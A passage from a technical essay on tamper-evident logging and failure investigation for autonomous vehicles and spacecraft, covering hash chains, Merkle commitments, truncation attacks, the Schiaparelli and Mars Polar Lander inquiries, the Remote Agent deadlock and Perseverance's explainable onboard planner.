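Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with its own key, derived from *A*₅₇ or the equivalent value for that record. A captor therefore cannot read the earlier records either, which matters for a military craft whose log shows where it has been. The operator can give an auditor the keys to selected records, which let the auditor read those records but not alter any.

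The vehicle must contact the trusted computer at the start, but the connection can be slow. Schneier and Kelsey describe one version in which a courier carries the opening messages on diskettes, and another in which somebody reads out roughly 22 digits over the telephone. Operators could easily do either before a vehicle leaves harbour. A later paper, *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs* (Kelsey and Schneier, 1999), reduces the data that a remote check requires.

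In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik say that the fingerprint and tag add at least 64 bytes to each record, half for each. They consider this too much for devices such as medical implants, but for the assumed vehicle it would come to only 5.5 megabytes in a month.

### A commitment in a quarter of a second

Anyone who knows *A*₀, including the operator, can forge the entire log. An outside auditor therefore needs a different kind of evidence, one that fixes the log's contents before anyone has a reason to change them. A Merkle tree makes this possible with very little data.

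The vehicle takes the fingerprints of a day's records, joins them in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats until a single 32-byte fingerprint, called the root, remains. This takes 12 rounds for 2,880 records. A change to any record would change the root. To prove later that a record belonged to that day's log, the vehicle or its operator has to produce only that record and 12 other fingerprints, which take up 384 bytes. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root, without seeing any of the other 2,879 records.

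*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses this method to log the actions of software agents. It also combines each new root with the previous one, so that every commitment covers all records up to that point. This is especially useful on an unreliable link, because if Tuesday's message is lost, Wednesday's still covers Tuesday's records.

On the assumed link, the 32-byte commitment takes about a quarter of a second to send, out of a daily window of 600 seconds. At the 35 bits a second of the Rota trial, it would take just over seven seconds. The commitment fills the smallest packet, 256 bits, of the modem that Murphy and colleagues used. The vehicle would need the next size up, 512 bits, to add two other useful items, the number of records and its own clock reading.

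The commitment protects an outside auditor only if someone other than the operator receives it promptly. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. They accept that a time-stamping service or a public register of fingerprints may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree on one in advance. A navy would probably prefer to send the 32 bytes to an inspector general or an allied authority. The root discloses nothing about the records, but publishing it at the moment of contact could reveal that the vehicle had just transmitted.

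In tests on synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. The mathematics practically guarantees this result for sealed records, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed. The measured overhead is more informative. The recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event. The extra bytes would roughly double the size of the assumed vehicle's log, which would still be tiny compared with its sonar recordings.

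A commitment does not oblige anyone to hand over the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the parties must arrange separately to keep the records available. If the operator claims to have lost the memory, the auditor has only the 32-byte commitment and cannot recover the records from it.

The files on shore need similar protection. If the operator can replace the stored weights of classifier 3.2, investigators will examine the wrong network even if the log is sealed. The vehicle can prevent this by recording a fingerprint of the software it is running, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do for their agents. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of a language model's whole history, including training data, evaluations, approvals and waivers. The proposal is meant for banks and hospitals,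 but the same record would suit a vehicle's classifier, since these steps all happen on shore.

### Deleting the latest records

Suppose the vehicle sends its commitment at 02:00, and an adversary hauls the vehicle out of the water at 20:00. The adversary deletes every log record after 14:00, when the vehicle began to follow one of the adversary's ships. Every remaining record has a valid fingerprint and tag, so the log looks as if the vehicle lost power at 14:00.

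Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and identify it as a weakness of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to detect missing records at the next contact, but Ma and Tsudik object that it cannot do so without a count of how many records there should be. A properly closed log ends with a special final record, so investigators can tell from its absence that something interrupted the vehicle. But they would also expect it to be missing if the vehicle had been rammed or had flooded.

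Ma and Tsudik solve this by keeping a single running tag for the whole log. Each time the vehicle writes a record, it folds the new tag into the running one and erases the separate tag. Someone who captures the vehicle after record 57 finds only the running tag for all 57 records. To pass off a log of 50 records as complete, the captor would need the running tag as it stood after record 50, which no longer exists. The drawback is that a failed check doesn't identify the faulty record. Ma and Tsudik describe an extension that also keeps the separate tags, but it needs extra mechanisms to stop a captor from exploiting them.

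A genuine power failure can interrupt the vehicle after it has updated the tag but before it has saved the record. A captor can therefore delete records and then cut the power, leaving investigators unable to tell tampering from a crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that Blass and Noubir, who first formalised this attack, showed that all the secure logs then in existence were vulnerable to it. The paper credits only one design with resisting the simpler form of the attack. That design encrypts and shuffles the records so that an attacker cannot pick out the ones to remove. This weakness is serious for undersea vehicles because investigators are most likely to need the log after the kind of accident that cuts off the power.

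Frequent commitments limit how many records someone could delete undetected. In this example the authorities already have the root for everything up to 02:00, so they would detect any deletion from before then, but the 2,160 records written since are exposed. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a scheme for smart devices that would leave far fewer exposed, because the device sends a fingerprint of every record to a trusted party. For the assumed vehicle, the fingerprints would total 92 kilobytes a day, more than the link can carry. If a covert vehicle sends nothing, all the records from its mission are exposed.

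Schneier and Kelsey suggest that when two machines meet, each can write the other's latest fingerprint into its own log. This might help silent vehicles, since two of them a few metres apart could do it with a faint signal. An adversary who later captured one vehicle could not remove its records from before the meeting without creating a mismatch with the other's log. Schneier and Kelsey also note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, so write-once memory would be a more direct defence, though it doesn't help if the adversary keeps the memory or drops it back into the sea.

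The people who recover a vehicle also have to check every tag in the log. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that when someone inspects the log while it is still on the machine, the trusted computer should verify only the last tag, reasoning that it covers everything before it. Ma and Tsudik found that a captor can defeat this check by altering old records, recalculating the chain and making a valid tag for the latest record with the key now on board. The old tags no longer match the altered records, but nobody discovers this until the shore computer checks them one by one.

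### Keeping time without satellites

A hash chain establishes the order in which one vehicle wrote its records but not when it wrote them. Under SPARTA's sample requirements, spacecraft must time-stamp audit records from an internal clock, in steps of 1.5 seconds and in a form convertible to universal time. The requirements set no limit on clock drift. At the drift assumed for the survey vehicle's clock, the error would exceed 1.5 seconds after about 17 days.

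The daily commitment provides an independent check on the vehicle's clock. If it arrives at 02:00:10 from 10 kilometres away, the sound took almost seven seconds to travel, so the vehicle must have written every record it covers before about 02:00:03. If the message also includes the vehicle's own clock reading, people on shore can calculate the clock's error at each contact and correct the times in between, assuming it drifts steadily. They need to know the vehicle's distance to do this, because a one-second clock error looks the same as a 1,500-metre error in position. The vehicles in Murphy and colleagues' 2011 trial used the same relationship to calculate their distance from one another. They carried accurate clocks, synchronised them at the surface, and measured how long each message took to arrive.

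Exchanged fingerprints can sometimes show the order of events without clocks. If vehicle B's log contains a fingerprint from vehicle A, A wrote the records that fingerprint covers before B wrote any entry that comes after the fingerprint in its own log.

An intruder may also change the clock. SPARTA lists this as a way to misrepresent when something happened. If the intruder moves the clock by an hour, the vehicle's times will no longer fit with when its messages arrived. A change of two seconds could easily pass for drift, yet may be enough to reverse the recorded order of a warning and a manoeuvre.

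### False data with a valid seal

A sealed log can be intact but wrong. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect records written after an attacker takes control, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey repeated that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully in the first place. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that their recorder protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that it receives every event. If a fault or an intruder stops the planner from passing on its decisions, the log will have gaps that no fingerprint can reveal. Such gaps are easier to spot if the vehicle writes a record every 30 seconds, even when nothing has happened.

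False data may also enter the log as sensor readings. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) demonstrated this in a NASA simulation of a small satellite. A compromised component sent false readings that appeared to come from the instrument that measures which way the satellite is pointing. The ground software accepted and archived them as genuine, and nobody could have told from the ground logs alone that they were false. Sealing the log would not have helped, because a hash chain would have preserved the false readings just as it would real ones. The experiment covered only one instrument on a simulated satellite and assumed an insider in the supply chain with detailed knowledge of the craft. It shows that such an attack is possible, but not how likely it is.

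Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend that each component prove its identity before the rest of the satellite accepts its data. This would stop an impostor, though it would use some power and computing time. It would not help with a genuine sensor that is broken, or one that an adversary is deceiving from outside, for example with a decoy that sounds like a submarine. They also recommend comparing readings with other sensors and with the laws of physics, which covers more of these cases. An undersea vehicle's depth plus its height above the bottom should roughly equal the charted depth of the water, so where the chart is accurate, this comparison will reveal a pressure sensor that has drifted by 20 metres. Investigators can make the same comparison months later, but only if the vehicle kept the readings from both instruments. Protecting the depth readings is not enough if the ring buffer overwrites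 the height readings.

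## Reconstructing failures from the records that survive

When a machine fails out of contact, investigators work backwards from the records that reached them. They put the recorded events in order and list the causes that could have produced them. If they have the software and its inputs, they can also replay a decision by running the software on those inputs and checking whether it makes the same choice. They then change one input at a time to find out which ones affected the decision. Finally, they state what they could not determine.

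Few investigations get through all of this, usually because the records are incomplete. The European lander Schiaparelli, which crashed on Mars in October 2016, left enough data for most of it. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, sent no data during its descent.

### Schiaparelli: partial telemetry and a traced error

ESA built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission. During the descent it sent live telemetry at 8 kilobits a second to the spacecraft that had carried it there. It stored other data to send after landing, and the crash destroyed them. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the report by the inquiry board he chaired, gives the sequence of events:

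| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| About a second later | The parachute inflates, and the module swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar data, although a consistency check has failed |
| 14:46:49 | The module releases its back shell and parachute |
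| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:22 | The signal ends |
| 14:47:28 | The module hits the ground at about 150 metres a second (estimated) |

The module released its parachute and stopped its thrusters far too high. The board traced this back to the moment the parachute opened, when the rotation sensor reached its maximum reading and set a flag. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the module was turning constantly at that maximum rate, but the module was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second. The software added up the assumed rotation and calculated an orientation that was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

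This error did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would give an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. No check rejected a negative altitude. The software detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed, but its designers had planned only for a faulty radar. Since the module could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use it anyway after five seconds. Because the calculated altitude was low enough, the software then released the parachute and cut the thrusters after the minimum three seconds.

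Investigators still had to determine whether the sensor had reached its maximum because it was faulty or because the module really had swung that fast. Engineers tested the sensor under harsher rotation and jolts than before, and it worked normally. They could also check its readings independently using telemetry from accelerometers in the same unit. The unit sat some distance from the module's centre of gravity, so any rotation also produced an acceleration there. The rotation calculated from the accelerometers agreed well with the gyroscopes' measurements. Two searches of the hardware's quality records found no defect that could explain the swing. When NASA's specialists simulated the parachute with their own, more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs. The board concluded that the swing was real and that the mission's designers should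 have expected it.

ESA had a rough account of this failure within five weeks. Its *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) identified the sensor's maximum reading as the anomaly. According to an ESA statement carried by the magazine RocketSTEM, computer simulations of the control system reproduced the early parachute release and the brief thruster firing when given the same erroneous information.

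Changing the inputs then showed which error mattered. The software had a second bug, which could give the rotation the wrong sign while the sensor was at its limit. Tests after the flight showed that the sign made no difference, because the software would have built up just as large an error in the other direction. Someone reading the code after the crash could easily have blamed this bug. The length of time the flag stayed up did matter. The engineers had believed it would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when they accepted the sensor. At an illustrative 150 degrees a second, a false rotation adds up to 165 degrees in 1.1 seconds but only about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds. Tolker-Nielsen writes that with a 15-millisecond flag the landing would probably have succeeded.

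He is right to say "probably", because recorded inputs are valid only until the altered software does something different. If Schiaparelli had kept its parachute, it would have been somewhere else a second later, and the real radar readings would no longer have applied. From then on, investigators need a simulator to supply the readings, and their answer depends on how well it represents the parachute, the air and the engines. The mission's simulator had left out the fluctuations in the parachute's area that, on the board's analysis, could alone explain the swing. Schiaparelli also never reached the final powered descent, so there was no flight evidence that this stage would have worked.

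Changing one thing at a time can also reveal more than one cause. The board thought the module might still have landed after the sensor error if the software had checked whether its altitude estimate was plausible and switched to a backup method. If so, the long flag and the missing check were both necessary for the crash. Investigators cannot determine from the records which deserves more blame, and the board listed both, along with poor parachute modelling and weak control of subcontractors.

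Gusts, uneven inflation and the parachute's own motion may all have contributed to the swing, but the board did not work out how much each had added. The module's spin had also changed unexpectedly during entry, from 16 degrees a second to 18 and then to 12. The board suspected that the module's thermal blankets had come apart unevenly, but it did not investigate in depth once it had found no link with the crash. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) describes how researchers used inertial and radar data from the telemetry to rebuild the module's path and estimate the winds it met.

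### Mars Polar Lander: a probable cause without telemetry

Mars Polar Lander turned to its entry position on 3 December 1999, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. Its signal ended as planned, but nobody heard from it again. Its managers had decided to spend money only on things that directly helped it land, so they left out a transmitter for the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls this decision defensible for one project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme, because it left the designers of later landers with nothing to learn from.

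The search afterwards produced no evidence either. Stanford University reported a faint signal, which turned out to come from inside its own receiver. An orbiting spacecraft photographed more than 300 square kilometres around the landing site, but the lander would have covered only one or two of nearly 150 million pixels, and nobody found it.

JPL's review board had no timeline to work from, so it began by listing 33 ways in which the lander could have failed. For each, it asked whether the design and testing of that part were robust or fragile, and whether the function had worked during the flight to Mars. It considered a failure plausible if the function was fragile and nobody had been able to check it in flight. The board rated seven failures plausible, 24 plausible but unsupported, and two implausible. It warned that these ratings were not probabilities.

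One of the seven stood out because engineers could test it on Earth. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, so that the software could stop the engines at touchdown. Tests on the lander before launch, on a development model and on the next lander in the series all showed that the jolt of the legs unfolding could set off these sensors. The software accepted any signal that lasted two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals lasted that long. The software was meant to ignore signals from before the last 40 metres of the descent, but a programming error left them in memory. At 40 metres it would have found a stored touchdown signal and stopped the engines. The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres a second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the intended 2.4.

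JPL's board had little doubt that this was the probable cause, and thought it almost certain that at least one leg had produced a false signal. But its argument applies only if the lander reached 40 metres in working order. If a micrometeoroid had pierced the heat shield, the lander would have been destroyed before it reached that height, and no flight data rule this out. The board therefore kept the other six candidate causes open.

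The three legs also complicate any test that changes one input at a time. Suppose two legs gave false signals. If investigators corrected either signal alone, the other would still stop the engines, so each signal would appear harmless. They would have to correct both together to find the fault.

Two small probes, Deep Space 2, travelled with the lander and disappeared on the same day. The board found four plausible failures for the probes and no reason to prefer any. Neither the lander nor the probes had returned data from the descent, so the board's findings differed because of what engineers could test on the ground. Mars Climate Orbiter had been lost ten weeks earlier, and the decisive evidence for its loss was on Earth all along. Young told the House Science Committee, in *Testimony of Thomas Young*, that the contractor had supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric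 ones.

A list of possible failures is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Before the lander arrived, more than 50 senior JPL specialists looked for ways it could fail, and they identified premature engine shutdown as one. They dropped their concern after the contractor described how it had designed and tested the software. The software did not behave as described, and nobody had tested the touchdown sensing with the lander set up as it would fly.

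### Diagnosing the Remote Agent from Earth

On 17 May 1999 NASA gave control of a working spacecraft, Deep Space 1, to a program called the Remote Agent. The program contained a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults. At about seven the next morning, California time, the operators noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as expected.

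*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team diagnosed the failure. Telemetry indicated that the spacecraft was healthy and that most of the program was still running, but the executive was stuck. It could still accept simple commands, so the team used these to get more information about its state before stopping the experiment. By late that afternoon they had traced the fault to a few lines of code. The Mars Polar Lander board could not do this because the lander had not survived.

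The executive was running several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them depended on signals from each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, set out how they became stuck:

1. The first thread checked a counter, found that no new signal had arrived, and was about to go to sleep until one did.
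2. Before it fell asleep, the second thread sent a signal and the counter went up.
3. The first thread had already done its check, so it went to sleep anyway and missed the signal.
4. The second thread then waited for a reply that only the first could send.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They prevent it with a critical section, which makes the check and the sleep a single step that no other thread can interrupt. The executive's code lacked one at this point.

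Replaying the recorded inputs would probably not have revealed the fault. The two threads had run through the same code thousands of times on the ground without getting stuck, because the signal never arrived in the brief gap between the check and the sleep. The same inputs can produce different results depending on the order in which the threads' steps run. Two threads of only ten steps each can take turns in 184,756 different orders, and an ordinary log doesn't record which one occurred. Designers can make the system record every switch between threads, but this makes the log larger and may slow the program enough to change its timing.

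Havelund and colleagues tried another approach, model checking, which uses a tool to work through every possible order of steps in a simplified copy of the program. As a test, they spent the weekend after the failure looking for the error in the source code without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines on Friday and passed them to a second group on Saturday. By Sunday morning the second group had built a small model of the code, and the tool had found the deadlock.

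This was an impressive result, but they already knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several of them recognised the pattern because they had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier. Model checking establishes only that a deadlock could happen, and the evidence that it did happen came from the telemetry. Together, they make this one of the best-supported diagnoses of its kind.

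The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. The original program ran again on Friday, on a new six-hour plan, and met the remaining goals. On 28 May, Nayak and colleagues were still trying to find out why some supporting software had failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state.

### Missing inputs, rounding and changed models

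A replay of the Remote Agent also went wrong because of a missing input. On the first day, telemetry showed its planner searching for a plan differently from how it had in ground tests. The team thought conditions on the spacecraft and in the laboratory were practically identical, but eventually found that the two had different versions of a file listing asteroids to photograph, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The plan was still correct. If it had been faulty, engineers running the laboratory copy would have got a good plan from the wrong file and might have concluded that the software was sound. Logging a fingerprint of each input file, as suggested earlier for software, would reveal such a mismatch in seconds.

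A program's decision can depend on inputs that are harder to save than a file, such as the clock time, a random number or a value left in memory from an hour before. To make the decision replayable, designers have to record all of these or set them to known values. Investigators may also have an input that their test equipment cannot take. Tolker-Nielsen notes that engineers could not feed simulated motion to the rotation sensor on Schiaparelli's test bench, so they never tested the sensor and the navigation software together on the bench.

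A subtler problem is that processors that do many calculations at once can get different totals from the same numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor running a neural network splits long sums among many small units. Some programs combine the partial results in whatever order the units finish, which can vary between runs.

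Rounding differences normally change a network's output very little, but they can change a decision that depends on a threshold. In the invented survey case, the score of 0.48 was too far below the 0.60 threshold for rounding to matter. If it had been 0.6000001, the vehicle would have gone straight ahead, but a replay might produce 0.5999999 and a turn. Investigators might then suspect a forged log or the wrong software version. Designers can force the processor to add in a fixed order, though this usually slows it down. They can also save the original score, so that investigators can accept a replay with a very close score and check separately how near the original was to the threshold.

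A model that changes in service is a bigger obstacle. If the vehicle's classifier keeps learning, the network recovered on day 30 will differ from the one that caused the turn on day nine. Investigators could start from the original network and repeat every update in order, but they would need all the training data, and small rounding differences might grow with each update. Saving copies is simpler. A 20-megabyte network saved daily would take up 600 megabytes in a month. The copy from the start of day nine would still differ from the network in use that afternoon, so the vehicle should also save a copy just before any decision serious enough to trigger a recording.

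People can also change software while it is in service. If the managers of Deep Space 1 had sent the correction, the records from Tuesday and Friday would have come from two different programs, and engineers would have needed both programs to replay the week.

### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity made its 72nd and last flight on Mars on 18 January 2024, a short vertical hop to check the aircraft after its previous flight had ended early. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began its descent 19 seconds into the flight, and by 32 seconds it was on the ground and out of contact. Contact resumed the next day, and photographs that arrived later showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

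JPL and AeroVironment, a company that helped build the helicopter, published their conclusions in December 2024. Ingenuity estimated its movement by tracking pebbles and other features in images of the ground. It had come down among steep, smooth ripples of sand, where the camera had little to track. The investigators think that the navigation software therefore got the sideways speed wrong and that the helicopter landed hard on a slope. It tilted so quickly that all four blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook violently enough to tear off the rest of one blade, and the surge in power demand cut communication.

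This account explains a good deal of evidence, including where the blades broke and why the signal stopped. But Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said it was only the scenario the team considered most likely among several that fitted the available data. He pointed out that they had no black box or eyewitnesses. The photographs show the damage but not the last seconds of flight, so investigators had to infer the order of events from how the pieces had broken.

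### Two vehicles lost under the ice

Investigators of underwater failures often have fewer records. Autosub2, a British research vehicle, disappeared beneath Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in February 2005, under about 200 metres of ice, with the data from that mission in its memory. A formal inquiry could not determine the cause but considered a technical fault most likely. The main candidates were an abort command given in error and a loss of power.

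These two possibilities are difficult to tell apart from outside. The vehicle was slightly buoyant, so in either case it would have drifted up and come to rest against the ice. A message of a few bytes with the battery voltage and the last command might have shown which one occurred, if the vehicle had sent it and anyone had been close enough to receive it. Storing more sonar data in the vehicle's memory would not have helped.

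Ran, a HUGIN vehicle operated by the University of Gothenburg, was lost beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in January 2024. Two years earlier it had spent 27 days mapping the underside of the same shelf, travelling as far as 17 kilometres in. This time it failed to arrive at its meeting point after a dive. The team searched with acoustic equipment, drones and a helicopter and found nothing. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer in charge, said the team knew only that something unexpected had happened under the ice.

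The surviving records of Ran's earlier dives are good evidence that its navigation could cope with the shelf in 2022, but they don't show what was different in 2024. The team can list possible causes, such as a collision with the ice or a software fault, but it has no timeline to compare them with and nothing to replay. Engineers also can't look for the fault in similar hardware, as the Mars Polar Lander board did, unless they have some idea which part to test.

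### Collisions in US Navy tests

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had the opposite problem, with plenty of witnesses but little public evidence. Reuters obtained videos of a crash and reported in August that two uncrewed boats, one from Saronic and one from BlackSea Technologies, had collided the month before in a test off California. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

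A person whom Reuters did not name attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The Navy declined to comment on the collision.

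A video can show that one boat was stationary and the other was moving, but not whether the moving boat failed to detect the obstacle, detected it and responded wrongly, or never received an order to stop. The boats' logs could probably show which of these happened, and the Navy should be able to recover the logs because both accidents happened in tests with people nearby. But Reuters' report included no timeline from the logs, no software versions and no account of which person made which error, so outsiders have to rely on one anonymous source for the cause.

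### Surviving data and certainty

| Case | Data that survived | Cause | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Telemetry, the source code and a spacecraft that engineers could still query | Two threads waiting for each other | Very high; a second team found the same fault independently |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Live telemetry until about six seconds before impact | Rotation error led to a negative altitude | High for the chain of errors; the forces behind the swing are only partly settled |
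| Ingenuity, 2024 | Some flight data, and photographs of the damage | Navigation failed over smooth sand | Most likely of several scenarios |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | None from the descent; tests on similar hardware | False touchdown signal stopped the engines | Probable, with six other candidates open |
| Deep Space 2, 1999 | None from the descent | Four candidates | Undecided |
| Autosub2, 2005 | None from the vehicle's last mission | False abort or loss of power suspected | Undecided |
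| Ran, 2024 | None from the last dive | None identified | Unknown |
| US Navy boats, 2025 | Videos; no logs made public | Software failures and human error, according to an unnamed source | Outsiders cannot check |

Investigators are mostly more certain of a failure's cause when they have more data, but the kind of data matters more than the amount. Schiaparelli's link was no faster than a good acoustic modem, but it was enough because it carried the rotation readings, the sensor's flag and each change of mode. The board still recommended that later missions reconsider which measurements to send live at each stage of a landing. Mars Polar Lander is the exception in the table. Investigators identified a probable cause without any descent data because the false signals appeared in ground tests, and most lasted long enough for the software to accept them. An error that depends on a rare coincidence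 of timing or an unusual patch of seabed might never appear in such tests.

Most of these machines ran conventional software, which made the last step of each investigation easier. Once engineers had used the records to locate the fault in the program, they found a rule that somebody had written, such as the instruction to trust the radar after five seconds. They could see why it was wrong and change it. If engineers used the same methods to trace a failure to a neural network that had scored a fishing boat at 0.91 as a submarine, they would find millions of weights and no such rule. They could still replay the recording, alter the sound to see when the score fell, and estimate which parts of the sound most influenced it, but they might not know what the network had learned to recognise.

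## Explaining the choices of onboard planners

An onboard planner is a program that chooses which activities a machine will carry out and when. The Perseverance rover's planner follows rules that people wrote, so engineers can find out exactly why it left an activity out of the plan. Either the activity could not meet a particular constraint, or activities with a higher priority had already taken the time or energy it needed.

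### How Perseverance builds a schedule

People on Earth send the rover a plan file that covers one or more days. According to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the file lists each activity's priority, expected duration, permitted start times and power draw, along with any activities that must finish before it starts. Operators also set limits for the whole plan, such as the minimum battery charge.

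*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes how the planner searches for a schedule. It takes one activity at a time, starts with the permitted start times and removes those that would break a limit. It then picks one of the remaining times, or leaves the activity out if there are none, and moves on to the next activity. The planner also has to schedule heating, because motors and instruments must be warm before use, and naps, because the rover uses more power awake than its generator supplies.

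The planner never looks ahead to later activities or goes back to move one it has already placed. This can produce a worse schedule, but it saves computing time on a 133-megahertz processor that runs about 90 software tasks. In its first year of service, the planner took an average of six seconds to make a schedule.

Rover activities often finish sooner than forecast. *Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on the earlier Curiosity rover took on average 28% less time than predicted. On Perseverance, a separate program called the controller handles small differences by starting activities early or late. For larger differences, the planner makes a new schedule. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the planner has made between 5 and 55 schedules in a Martian day. By 25 September 2025 it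 had run 10,688 times over 656 Martian days, according to Chien.

### Three activities and one energy limit

In an invented case, a rover can spend 500 watt-hours before its battery reaches the minimum charge. Its operators have requested three activities:

| Priority | Activity | Energy needed | Energy available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive | 300 Wh | 500 Wh | Scheduled |
| 2 | Panorama | 150 Wh | 200 Wh | Scheduled |
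| 3 | Rock measurement | 120 Wh | 50 Wh | Dropped |

The planner dropped the rock measurement, which needed 120 watt-hours, because the two activities with higher priority had left only 50. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause of the decision, and anyone with the plan file and the battery reading can check it.

A scientist will probably also ask what would have had to change for the planner to keep the measurement. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation, because it compares what happened with something that did not. The planner would have kept the measurement if the battery had held another 70 watt-hours, if the drive had needed no more than 230, or if the panorama had needed no more than 80. It would also have kept the measurement if the operators had ranked it above the panorama, but then it would have dropped the panorama, for which only 80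 watt-hours would have been left. No ranking could have kept all three activities, because together they need 570 watt-hours.

Timing conflicts are harder to explain. Suppose the battery is full, the panorama can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and the measurement can start only at 10:00. Each takes an hour and uses the rover's mast. The planner places the panorama at 10:00 and then drops the measurement, although both would have fitted if the panorama had started at 11:00. "The mast was busy" is true, but it could lead a scientist to think the two observations were incompatible. A full explanation has to add that the planner never moves an activity once it has placed it.

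### Crosscheck and the conflicts it finds

JPL built a tool called Crosscheck to answer such questions about real plans. It runs on Earth, where a scheduler called Copilot uses the same basic method as the rover. Agrawal and colleagues explain how Crosscheck finds the point in the priority order where an activity no longer fits. It reruns the scheduler with shorter lists of activities, halving the range of possible failure points each time, so a list of 64 takes about six reruns. Leaving out an activity that the failed one depends on would give a wrong answer, so Crosscheck ignores a dependency until the list includes the activities that could satisfy it.

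In the energy example, the measurement fits after the drive but not after the panorama, even though the drive used twice as much energy. For energy failures, Crosscheck therefore lists everything that used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first, and people decide what to change. The list can be too long because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused a later shortage.

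For timing failures, the tool looks for the smallest set of constraints that the activity cannot satisfy together. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three. In the worst case, the number of steps grows in proportion to *n* × 2ⁿ for *n* kinds of constraint. With the seven kinds that Crosscheck compares, this is roughly 900 steps, which is very little for a computer. In realistic plans, the largest conflict involved three kinds.

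The developers tested Crosscheck every week with the mission's science planners. The planners could usually tell what to change from the tool's notes alone, though some of its terms confused people with no background in scheduling. The developers reported this feedback themselves, and it dates from before the landing and includes no success rate.

### Explaining what the rover actually did

An explanation of the schedule made on Earth may not apply on Mars. Connell and colleagues point out that the simulation on Earth uses predicted temperatures and battery charge, while the rover responds to the real ones. Operators therefore use another tool to produce an "as-run" plan from telemetry, showing when activities actually happened.

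Engineers can find the reasons for a decision by replaying it. The rover sends a snapshot of each schedule with the conditions at its start and end, and a tool called test_gen reruns the planner's code from those starting conditions. Reich and Chien say this gives a full trace of the scheduling steps. The method suits a slow link because the rover sends only the inputs and the result, and engineers recompute the reasoning on Earth. They need the same software version and every relevant input, as the Remote Agent team discovered when its two asteroid files did not match.

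An activity may be missing even though the planner scheduled it, because the controller can cancel an activity that has waited too long. A trace of the planner's search will then show only that the planner scheduled it. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 also arose outside the planner, in the program that carried out the plans.

Operators can find even a correct trace surprising. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that people expect the rover to save energy by grouping activities sensibly, but it usually starts each one as early as it can. They add that engineers worked around limits in the heating software in ways that users cannot see, so the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics. The mission was also using three power models that nobody had reconciled, so an operator who checks the rover's choice against the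 wrong model could reject a true explanation.

### What operators would need at Neptune

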